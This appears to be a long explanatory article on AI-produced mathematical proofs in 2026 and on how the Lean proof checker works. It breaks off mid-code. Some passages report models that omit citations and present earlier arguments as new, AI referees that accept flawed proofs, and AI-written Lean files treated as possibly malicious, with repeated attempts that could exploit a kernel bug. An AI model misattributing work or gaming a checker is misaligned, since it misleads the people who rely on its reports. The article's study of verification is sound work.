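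Google's Aletheia system appeared to solve six of the ten problems, although experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the models solved perhaps eight, at least partially. Litt told Scientific American that they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

Eight out of ten is the number of problems with at least one apparently successful proof, so a referee can't use it to estimate how likely a given proof is to be correct. For example, if groups had submitted 50 proofs for each of the ten problems, and only eight of the 500 were correct, each for a different problem, AI would have solved 80% of the problems with 1.6% of its proofs correct.

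Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team, said the first round had shown how hard it can be to check the results. For the second round, the organizers planned to pay anonymous mathematicians to referee the proofs, and to run unreleased models themselves to rule out hidden human help.

### From one disproof to ten results

According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found existing solutions that he had missed.

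The company's next claim about Erdős was much stronger. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős believed that for large n, the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible.

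Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Bloom, who had been a critic in October, put his name to a paper in which mathematicians verified the disproof. Other researchers soon used the disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers by outside researchers, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that refutes another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. This case favoured human checking because there was only one result, it concerned a famous problem, and several experts wanted to read it.

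On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results in nearly 250 pages. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, had found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each result. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten results cost roughly $2,000, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

Experts soon complained about the citations. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University pointed out that the proof about packing balls in high dimensions relies on an argument from his 2016 paper and that OpenAI presented the argument as new. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, traced the key step of another result to papers from 2016 and 2019. He blamed the company's publicity and thought its mathematicians had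 tried to give proper credit. OpenAI replied that it met the usual standards for human mathematicians and promised small updates.

Missing citations are mainly a matter of credit, but they also make a proof harder to check. A referee who knows that an argument has been in print since 2016 can concentrate on what the new paper adds. Without the citation, the old and new parts look equally untested.

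### The August audit

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the most detailed public review of the ten results. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and Krzysztof Sienicki works at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published the form for the reviewers. They organized the reviews, wrote some of them, and acknowledge that they are not independent of the material they assess. They also used generative AI to help write and check the article.

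They collected reports on individual results, 18 as of 27 August, and asked how much each reviewer had checked. They did not reconstruct the ten proofs. They distinguished a confirmed error from a gap in a necessary step, an omission that a reader can fill in, and a check too shallow to support a verdict. They also warned that the 18 reports may not come from 18 independent reviewers.

| Result | Reports | What reviewers left open |
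|---|---|---|
| Density of ball packings in high dimensions | 2 | They did not rederive every estimate |
| Size of error-correcting codes | 2 | Some steps need a specialist |
| Groups that simpler groups cannot approximate | 2 | Conventions and nested parameters need careful matching |
| Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Mainly notation and exposition |
| Cost of computing the permanent of a matrix | 3 | How much of the method is new |
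| Repeated quantum games | 1 | Nothing confirmed, after the authors withdrew an objection |
| Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several steps are too compressed to verify |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | No second report |
| Two conjectures about extremal graphs | 2 | One calculation needs writing out |

No confirmed substantive error remained in a main result. The biggest reservation concerns the proof of Ehrhart's conjecture, which is about the largest volume a convex shape can have if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, but the other asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too brief to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this proof as incompletely verified, which seems right, since the second reviewer found no false statement but also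 no way to complete the steps.

The withdrawn objection came from the Sienickis' own work on repeated quantum games. A lemma requires the average chance of failure in the remaining rounds to be greater than some number δ. OpenAI's manuscript marks failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. If δ is 10% and the players win 95% of the remaining rounds, the chance of failure is 5%, so the real condition is false, but the altered one is true because 95% is more than 10%. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which does not appear in the manuscript.

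Later research supports some of the results more strongly than the reports do. In the closest vector problem, the goal is to find the point of a regular grid that is nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that in n dimensions it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor n^(1/400) of the shortest. In a preprint, Song proves this for the larger factor n^(1/8 − ε), where ε can be any small positive number. In a million dimensions, the factors are about 1.035 and nearly 5.6. Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so if Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it.

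Zhou's separate disproof of Connes's conjecture supports only part of OpenAI's theorem, because it gives one pair of counterexamples and OpenAI claims an infinite family. Zhou also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so the confirmation is not purely human.

The audit is a useful guide to what still needs checking. It would be much stronger evidence if its authors had not helped produce the reviews and if every result had at least two independent readers.

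### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's announcement of 8 September about the Navier–Stokes equations left even less time for outside review. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. More than 8,000 people signed a statement that the company had rushed the announcement without leaving time to write up the work properly or cite earlier research, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

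OpenAI then helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid using the results as marketing.

The 722 manuscripts followed on 6 October. They cover 372 groups of related results from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company had only partly followed the advisory group's recommendations. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Peter Woit, a critic at Columbia University, noted in *Slopocalypse* that the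 group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. He suspected that the Navier–Stokes formalization was unreliable and asked whether readers could trust the hundreds of new ones.

About 42% of the main results had Lean formalizations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the underlying numbers as 300 main results among 719 manuscripts. But The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), counted only 127 papers with Lean code. The sources may be counting different things, and in either case a reader who relies on a particular result has to look it up. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

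OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over the sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 can't serve as an error rate, because hardly anyone had read the rest.

The reliability of the proofs OpenAI published also depends on the problems it left out. Suppose the model solved 340 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. If OpenAI's internal checks passed every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones, about 37 wrong proofs would pass, and roughly one published proof in ten would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and the model may have reported that it couldn't solve many of the problems. But the example shows why Andrew Sutherland of MIT had good reason to ask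 OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Readers disagreed about the quality of the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the papers he looked at. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Kontorovich, who wrote that anyone who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would receive an instant Fields Medal. That paper was not typical, because people had edited it for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

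The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, answered by imagining G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan. Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in these papers if they understood them. His reply addresses whether the results are welcome, but mathematicians still have to check them.

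### The burden on journals

OpenAI published the manuscripts on GitHub, so no journal had to handle them. By Signal Desk's count, 419 of them had no formalized main result. If OpenAI had submitted those to journals and each had been assigned two referees, the journals would have needed 838 reports. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in or near his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

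Editors usually handle such a volume of papers by rejecting unreadable ones without sending them to a referee. A senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). This policy protects referees, and authors who want readers should write clearly. But it would also reject some correct theorems, and it would not stop wrong proofs written in fluent prose.

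Mathematicians had warned about this pressure before the large releases. Sixteen specialists published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in June 2026, and it had 1,854 signatures when Kasanmascheff wrote about it in *Leiden Declaration*. The signatories warn that plausible but unreliable AI proofs will strain peer review if institutions treat speed as a substitute for verifiable proof. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the declaration emphasizes transparency, human responsibility, disclosure and independent verifiability.

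In August, OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories and argued that honest attribution means naming the AI system as the source of a proof. The company has met the demands for disclosure and responsibility more fully than the declaration's other demands, since outsiders can't run its model or see most of its prompts. The prompts would help settle disputes over credit. Readers don't need them to know that a theorem is true if a computer has checked the proof and experts have checked its statement, so one could object that the declaration asks for too much. That objection covers only results with formal proofs.

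Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch, Infobae's source, that he thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Experts could then have spent their time on the formal statements and the ideas, while OpenAI worked on the remaining proofs.

### AI systems as referees

AI systems can also referee informal proofs. They work quickly and don't tire during long proofs, but they sometimes accept flawed ones. In one 2025 test, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs, or about 15%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 27%.

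Some newer checkers look better, but the tests are small. The strict step-by-step checker that objected to the zero entries in a matrix rejected all 10 wrong proofs it was given. A checker with a false acceptance rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so this result doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5. Nobody appears to have published a false acceptance rate for the newest models on a large set of research proofs.

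Even an accurate figure from such a test could be too optimistic for a journal, because authors can try again. Suppose an author has an AI system write five different flawed proofs of a false theorem. If the AI referee has an independent 15% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is 56%. Human referees can also mistakenly accept a proof on the fifth attempt, but they work slowly and remember the earlier attempts.

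Adding AI referees helps only if they make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same error, and a referee may overlook an error in a proof written by a model from its own family. AI referees that work from the same extracted text could also repeat the mistake with the missing bar, because they would all be given the same wrong formula.

An AI referee is more useful when it reports a specific error, because a person can check that error without reading the whole proof. When Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile October results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". A verdict like that is of little use to an editor unless it identifies a specific step as false, which the author then has to repair or justify. An acceptance gives the editor nothing comparable to check, so journals could reasonably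 use AI referees to find errors long before they use them to certify proofs.

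## How a proof checker works

Lean checks a proof by calculation, whereas an AI referee gives an opinion. The calculation checks whether a piece of code has the right type, as compilers have done for decades, and anyone with a copy of the proof can repeat it.

### Statements as types

In a programming language, a type is the kind of thing an expression stands for. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number. A function that doubles a number has the type Nat → Nat, because it takes a natural number and returns one. If someone applies this function to the word "cat", a compiler that checks types rejects the program without running it, because "cat" isn't a Nat.

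Lean treats mathematical statements as types too. The elements of the type 2 + 2 = 4 are the proofs of that statement. A false statement such as 2 = 1 is a type with no elements, so it has no proof. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that proving a statement p means producing an expression t whose type is p, written t : p. Lean checks the proof by checking that t has this type.

Each way of combining statements corresponds to something programmers already use.

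| Statement | What a proof of it consists of |
|---|---|
| p and q | A pair, with a proof of p and a proof of q |
| p or q | A proof of one of them, labelled to show which |
| If p, then q | A function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
| Not p | A function that turns any proof of p into a contradiction |
| Every n has property P | A function that takes any n and returns a proof that n has P |
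| Some n has property P | A particular n, with a proof that it has P |

A theorem with a condition is therefore a function that takes a proof of the condition as input. In the puzzle that "proves" 2 = 1, for example, the cancelling rule needs an element of the type x − y ≠ 0 as input, and no such element exists.

This correspondence is named after the logician Haskell Curry, who noticed parts of it in the 1930s, and William Howard, who extended it in notes he circulated in 1969. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn found it independently. In 1967 he began work on Automath, the first practical system to use the idea. Automath was a language for writing complete mathematical theories that a computer could check. By 1976 his student L. S. van Benthem Jutting had translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, into Automath and checked it by machine. Leonardo de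 Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it.

### One proof, checked line by line

A very small theorem is enough to show the whole check: for any statements p and q, p ∧ q implies q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and".

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line introduces two statements, p and q, and gives the name h to an assumed proof of p ∧ q. After the last colon on that line comes the statement to prove, q ∧ p. The second line is the proof. It takes the second part of h, then the first part, and pairs them in that order. The types work out as follows:

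1. h has type p ∧ q, by assumption.
2. And.right returns the second part of a pair, so And.right h has type q.
3. And.left returns the first part, so And.left h has type p.
4. And.intro takes two proofs and pairs them in the order given, so the whole expression has type q ∧ p.
5. The theorem states q ∧ p. The two types match, and the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose that the author writes the parts in the wrong order, as And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h).

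| Part of the proof | Type the theorem requires | Type in the correct proof | Type in the wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to And.intro | q | q | p |
| Second input to And.intro | p | p | q |
| Whole expression | q ∧ p | q ∧ p | p ∧ q |

The kernel rejects the second version because it only rebuilds the assumption p ∧ q, and p and q are different statements. A mathematician might find this pedantic, since "p and q" obviously means the same as "q and p", but that is the theorem to be proved. The rejection shows only that this expression doesn't prove the theorem, not that the theorem is false.

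The kernel unfolds definitions and does calculations when it compares the two types, so they don't have to match letter for letter. It treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number without further proof. For an unknown number n, Lean's definition of addition also lets the kernel reduce n + 0 to n. It can't reduce 0 + n this way, because the definition works through the second number, which here is unknown, so whoever writes the proof has to show 0 + n = n by induction. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing proof checkers, explains that a checker establishes that a proof is correct by computing the proof's type and testing whether it equals the stated type, up to such calculations.

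### From source text to the kernel

Few people write proofs as single expressions like the one above. They usually write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the expression. Here is a proof that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, e⟩
  simp [e, odd]
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
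  lia
```

The definition makes a number odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k. The word "by" begins the tactics, and each one changes what remains to be proved:

1. "intro" assumes that n is odd, which supplies a number k and a proof e that n = 2k + 1.
2. "simp" replaces n with 2k + 1 and unfolds the definition. The author now has to find a number m with (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2m + 1.
3. "exists" proposes m = 2k² + 2k.
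4. "lia", a tactic for arithmetic, proves the equation that is left.

Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes such a file. Lean first parses the text, turning a string of characters into a tree that shows which parts belong together. A program called the elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and has no tactics or abbreviations. The elaborator runs the tactics during this translation. The result is the proof term, a complete expression in the core language, which Lean sends to the kernel.

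The elaborator also fills in details that authors leave out. In the swap proof, And.intro has two hidden inputs, the statements that it joins. With all the hidden inputs shown, the proof is

```
@And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

where the @ signs tell Lean to expect the hidden inputs. A page of ordinary Lean can become a very long term, and hardly anyone reads it.

The elaborator also checks types, so in practice it would report the wrongly ordered proof before the kernel received it. The kernel checks everything again because the elaborator is large and may have bugs. If a faulty elaborator filled in q and p as the hidden inputs, the kernel would find that And.left h has type p where the term requires q. If the elaborator filled in p and q instead, the types of the parts would match, but the finished term would have type p ∧ q, which is not the type the theorem states.

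The kernel can be small because it doesn't run tactics or fill in missing details. When de Moura's team published *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* in 2015, the kernel layer containing the type checker was about 6,000 lines of C++. The kernel has gained features since then, but it is still a small part of the system.

### Why an unreliable author can write a reliable proof

Suppose an AI system writes the proof about odd squares and proposes m = 2k² + k in the third tactic. For k = 1, the odd number is 3 and its square is 9, but 2m + 1 is 7. The arithmetic tactic fails, Lean reports an error at that line, and the system can try another value. It may try a thousand wrong values before it finds a right one, but the finished proof will be as good as one that a careful mathematician wrote at the first attempt.

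The tactics can be unreliable as well. If a bug made "lia" report a proof of the false equation, the tactic would still have to supply a term of that type for the kernel to check, and no such term exists. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to express its proofs, however it finds them, as terms that a small checker can verify.

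A kernel without bugs never accepts a wrong proof, so an AI system can't get one past it by trying again, as it might with a referee. But if the kernel has a bug, more attempts give the system more chances to hit it.

The kernel checks a finished proof term the same way wherever the proof came from. But a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and it can change what symbols mean. Lean's guidance on validating proofs therefore treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI system's proof in an isolated environment, checks the resulting term outside it, and confirms that the term proves the trusted statement.

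### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Factoring is a familiar example of the difference between finding an answer and checking it. To find the factors of 8,633 by hand, a person might try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed at the 24th, 89. To check the answer, they only need to multiply 89 by 97.

Checking a given proof is routine, but finding one involves many choices at each step. With ten reasonable moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a checker only has to follow the one it receives. The real difference is smaller because good mathematicians and good AI systems don't search blindly. However, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so a search for a proof that doesn't exist may go on forever.

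In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reports that Lean's kernel rechecked Mathlib, a large library of mathematics, and the packages it depends on in about 45 minutes, running on a single thread of a laptop processor. Hundreds of people had contributed to Mathlib since 2017.

Once Lean has checked a theorem, later proofs need only its statement, so the kernel can also save time by checking different proofs in parallel. Avigad gave similar advice to human readers, but the kernel checks every lemma in full, whether or not the neighbouring steps look right.

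Some proofs, such as the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, take a lot of computation to check because they contain long calculations. Lean's developers acknowledge that someone could write an input on which the kernel never finishes, although as far as they know this has happened only when people did it deliberately. This would be inconvenient, but it would not lead to a false acceptance because the kernel would never accept the proof.

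### What acceptance means

When Lean accepts a theorem, the kernel has confirmed that the formal statement follows, by the rules of Lean's logic, from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. To rely on the theorem, a reader doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to know which axioms it used and whether the definitions and the statement mean what they appear to mean.

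The rules could in theory be inconsistent, in which case they would prove every statement, including false ones. Carneiro showed that the rules of the previous version of Lean are consistent if the usual axioms of set theory, together with some assumptions about very large infinite sets, are consistent. The result doesn't directly cover every feature of Lean 4, the current version. Still, most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so trusting Lean's rules requires few new assumptions.

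Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains what each one adds.

**propext** (propositional extensionality) makes two statements equal if each implies the other. For example, p ∧ q and q ∧ p imply each other, so an author can use this axiom to replace one with the other inside any larger statement. The wrongly ordered proof still fails because the kernel doesn't make the replacement automatically, so the author has to write it as a step.

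**Quot.sound** lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. In arithmetic modulo 7, the numbers 4 and 11 count as equal because both leave remainder 4 when divided by 7. Lean builds a new type for numbers modulo 7, and the axiom makes 4 and 11 equal in that type. Lean's library also uses the axiom to prove that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

**Classical.choice** produces an element of any type that has at least one. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so a definition can't normally extract the number x from a proof that some x satisfies x² = 2. With this axiom, the author can obtain such an x without a method for calculating it. *The axiom of choice*, a teaching page from Imperial College London, points out that Classical.choice can be seen as choosing an element from every nonempty type at once. It therefore easily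 implies the axiom of choice used in set theory.

Together, the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Mathematicians use this law constantly, for example when they prove that something exists by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Constructive mathematicians object to such proofs because the proofs may not provide an example. Lean's core rules don't include the law, so a constructive mathematician can check which theorems depend on these axioms and ignore those theorems.

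An author can also add new axioms, and Lean has no way to check that they are true. The following file proves that 2 = 1:

```
axiom convenient : 2 = 1
theorem two_eq_one : 2 = 1 := convenient
```

If 2 = 1 is added as an axiom, Lean's kernel correctly accepts the theorem 2 = 1, because it follows from that axiom. A full description of a result therefore includes the list of axioms as well as the fact that Lean accepted it.

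### "Sorry" and the list of axioms

People writing a long formal proof usually state the main lemmas first, use them to prove the theorem, and then go back to prove each lemma. Lean provides a placeholder called `sorry` for the missing parts. For example, an author who hadn't yet worked out the second half of the swap proof could write `And.intro (And.right h) sorry`, and Lean would accept it with a warning.

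Lean accepts "sorry" as a proof of p because "sorry" uses a special axiom, sorryAx, which supplies an element of any type. A proof of p is an element of type p, so sorryAx can supply one, just as it could supply a proof of 2 = 1. Lean's *Axioms* warns that sorryAx can prove anything and shouldn't be used in finished work.

The warning appears at the theorem that contains the placeholder. If another theorem uses that result, its own proof may look complete, and Lean's editor will show the usual check marks beside it. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), a newcomer asked how to be sure that a large proof didn't rest on an unproved lemma. Kyle Miller answered that the command "#print axioms", followed by the theorem's name, would show whether it did.

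The command follows every dependency back to the beginning and lists each axiom it finds. For the swap theorem, it reports that there are none. For a theorem in analysis, it would typically list the three standard axioms. The other possible entries need an explanation:

| Entry in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| propext, Quot.sound, Classical.choice | The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms |
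| sorryAx | Something the theorem depends on is unfinished |
| Lean.trustCompiler, or an axiom for a particular calculation | The proof relies on the result of a compiled program that the kernel did not check |
| Anything else | An author added an axiom, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom |

The third entry means that the kernel accepted a compiled program's answer without checking it. Some tactics allow this because a compiled program can do a long calculation much faster than the kernel. The reader then also has to trust Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Up to version 4.28, a single general axiom marked all such proofs. Since version 4.29, the main tactics that do this add a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which answers the kernel did not check.

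Even when a proof runs to millions of lines, this list takes only a few seconds to read. It rules out an unfinished lemma anywhere in the proof, provided that nobody has tampered with the file or with Lean.

### Isabelle, Rocq and Metamath

Other proof assistants also separate finding a proof from checking it, but in different ways. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is the closest to Lean. According to its manual, tactics build a proof term and a kernel checks the term's type, as in Lean. Rocq doesn't include the law of excluded middle by default, so users who want it import it as an axiom.

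Isabelle represents theorems as a protected kind of data defined by its kernel, and does not usually treat statements as types. The only way to create a theorem is to call one of the kernel's functions, which apply the rules of logic. A tactic can call these functions in any order. Because every theorem must be created this way, Isabelle doesn't have to store a complete proof term, although it can record one for a separate check.

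A Metamath checker does even less. Each step of a proof refers to an earlier axiom or theorem, and the checker substitutes expressions for the variables and compares the results. People have written Metamath checkers in a few hundred lines of code, short enough for a programmer to read in an afternoon. But the proof file has to contain every small step, so authors rely on separate tools to produce it.

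A theorem checked in any of these systems has much the same standing. AI companies probably prefer Lean more because of Mathlib than because of any difference between the kernels. An AI system trying to prove something new about prime numbers or surfaces can start from definitions and theorems already in Mathlib.

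## Translating a proof into formal language, and whether the statement survives

Even with Mathlib to start from, someone has to translate a new argument into Lean. Translating an informal statement and its proof this way is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does most of it. The kernel checks only the formal version, so if the translation changed the theorem, the kernel may well accept a proof of the changed theorem.

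### From a page of calculus to a Lean proof

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, work through a calculus theorem that shows how much a translator has to add. Take a function f on the interval from −1 to 1 that has a continuous derivative f′ and is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). The theorem is that the integral of f² over the interval is at most the integral of (f′)². On paper, the proof has three steps:

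1. Since f is odd, f(0) = 0, so f(x) is the integral of f′ from 0 to x.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f(x)² is at most the integral of (f′)² from 0 to 1, for every x between 0 and 1.
3. Integrate this from 0 to 1, then double both sides, because f² and (f′)² are symmetric about 0.

The translator begins with the definitions. Mathlib already has integrals and derivatives, but its basic derivative is for functions on the whole real line, and this f exists only on an interval. The simplest solution is to assume that f is odd and has a continuous derivative everywhere. The statement could then look like this:

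```
theorem odd_bound (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hodd : ∀ x, f (-x) = -f x) (hf : ContDiff ℝ 1 f) :
    (∫ x in (-1)..1, f x ^ 2) ≤ ∫ x in (-1)..1, deriv f x ^ 2
```

This isn't quite the theorem on paper, because it also restricts f outside the interval. The change is harmless here, since one can extend any suitable f beyond the interval with a straight line at each end. But Lean won't report the difference, so a person has to notice it and decide that it doesn't matter.

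Next, the translator divides the proof into lemmas, roughly one for each step, and writes "sorry" in place of each lemma's proof.

Filling those gaps is usually most of the work. In the AI-written draft that Chen and colleagues examine, Lean rejected the first step because two facts were missing. One was f(0) = 0, which follows from putting x = 0 in the definition of an odd function. The other was that the integral of f′ from 0 to x equals f(x) − f(0). This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, but Mathlib's version has conditions that most calculus teachers would not mention, so the translator has to prove that f′ is continuous and deduce that it is measurable and integrable on the interval.

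The program MathEye takes a draft formal proof, replaces the failed parts with the placeholder "sorry", and works out the smallest set of claims that would complete the proof. It then shows those claims to a mathematician in ordinary notation. MathEye completed 28 of 30 test problems, while five automatic systems together completed 9. The comparison gives MathEye an advantage, because the mathematician can confirm a claim without proving it and the program then assumes it. A proof completed that way depends on the mathematician's answer as well as on the kernel.

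Formal proofs also have many more parts than informal ones. DeDeo and Duede compare the two versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets whose elements have unusually few different sums. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled results, while the Lean version has at least 910 definitions, lemmas and theorems.

### What AI did to the cost

All this made formalization much slower than writing the informal proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk of about one working week per page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take one person more than three years, and research papers are denser than textbooks. As late as March 2026, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* estimated that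 formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it informally.

In September, the Navier–Stokes formalization took only 17 hours, according to OpenAI. That is elapsed time for a system that can run many agents at once, so it isn't comparable with one person's working hours. But a delay of less than a day is short enough for a company to formalize a result before announcing it.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows the change even more clearly. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalize a modern proof in Lean, with five years of funding and a plan to assume results already known in the 1980s. At the start of September 2026, an AI system completed a formalization in 11 days, according to New Scientist, as quoted in The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the system was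 Anthropic's and that its proof ran to 13 million lines of Lean.

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) lists two other very large projects that came later, both by the company Axiom: the classification of finite simple groups, announced on 26 October, and the Stacks Project (a huge online reference on algebraic geometry), announced on 4 November.

Guu's own project combined two existing bodies of Lean code. Moonshine is an unexpected link between the j-function from number theory and the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups called sporadic groups. The number 196,884 appears in the j-function and is one more than 196,883, a basic dimension of the Monster. The theorem explains this near match with an algebraic object whose symmetry group is the Monster and whose dimensions are the coefficients of the j-function, apart from one constant.

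One code library covered algebraic objects of this kind, and the other was Axiom's classification. The libraries used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu had to update the first before connecting them. They also represented the same algebra in different coordinates, so the project needed a formal proof that the two representations matched. Most of the effort went into making separately written pieces of formal mathematics work together, since mathematicians had known a proof of Moonshine since the 1990s.

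### People who formalize with and without AI

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps people who are formalizing a proof themselves. The seven participants all knew at least the basics of Lean, and most were postgraduate or postdoctoral researchers. Each received six problems with informal proofs, ranging from simple number theory to topology. They formalized three with any tools they liked and three without AI. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

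Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. With 21 attempts in each condition, that is about six more correct answers. AI had no clear effect on speed, since attempts took an estimated 7 minutes longer with it, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower. Nobody solved the hardest problem, with or without AI.

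Six of the seven participants used more than one tool, such as a search engine for Mathlib and a chatbot. Five did most of the formalization themselves and used AI for autocompletion or to find lemmas. Another combined several tools with a lot of manual work. The remaining participant, who had limited experience in Lean and mathematics, left most of the work to AI and solved only one of the six problems. One person can't establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the idea that the tools of the time required a user who could recognize bad suggestions.

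Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, 27 of whom gave usable answers about the role they wanted AI to have. Nineteen wanted it to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep creative or strategic control while working with AI, and four did not want to use it. The respondents came mainly from mailing lists and the social network X, so they may not be typical.

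The experiment and the survey predate the widespread use of AI agents that can work on a formalization for days, so the accuracy figures are out of date. People's wish for control may last longer. When a system writes millions of lines by itself, people can no longer direct each lemma. They can still decide which theorem it has to prove, if they can read the formal statement and tell whether it matches the theorem they meant.

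### Statements that compile but mean something else

Statement fidelity is whether the formal statement expresses what the informal theorem means. The kernel doesn't check this, because it has nothing to compare the formal statement with. Lean accepts all three of these theorems:

```
theorem impossible (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 1000 := by lia
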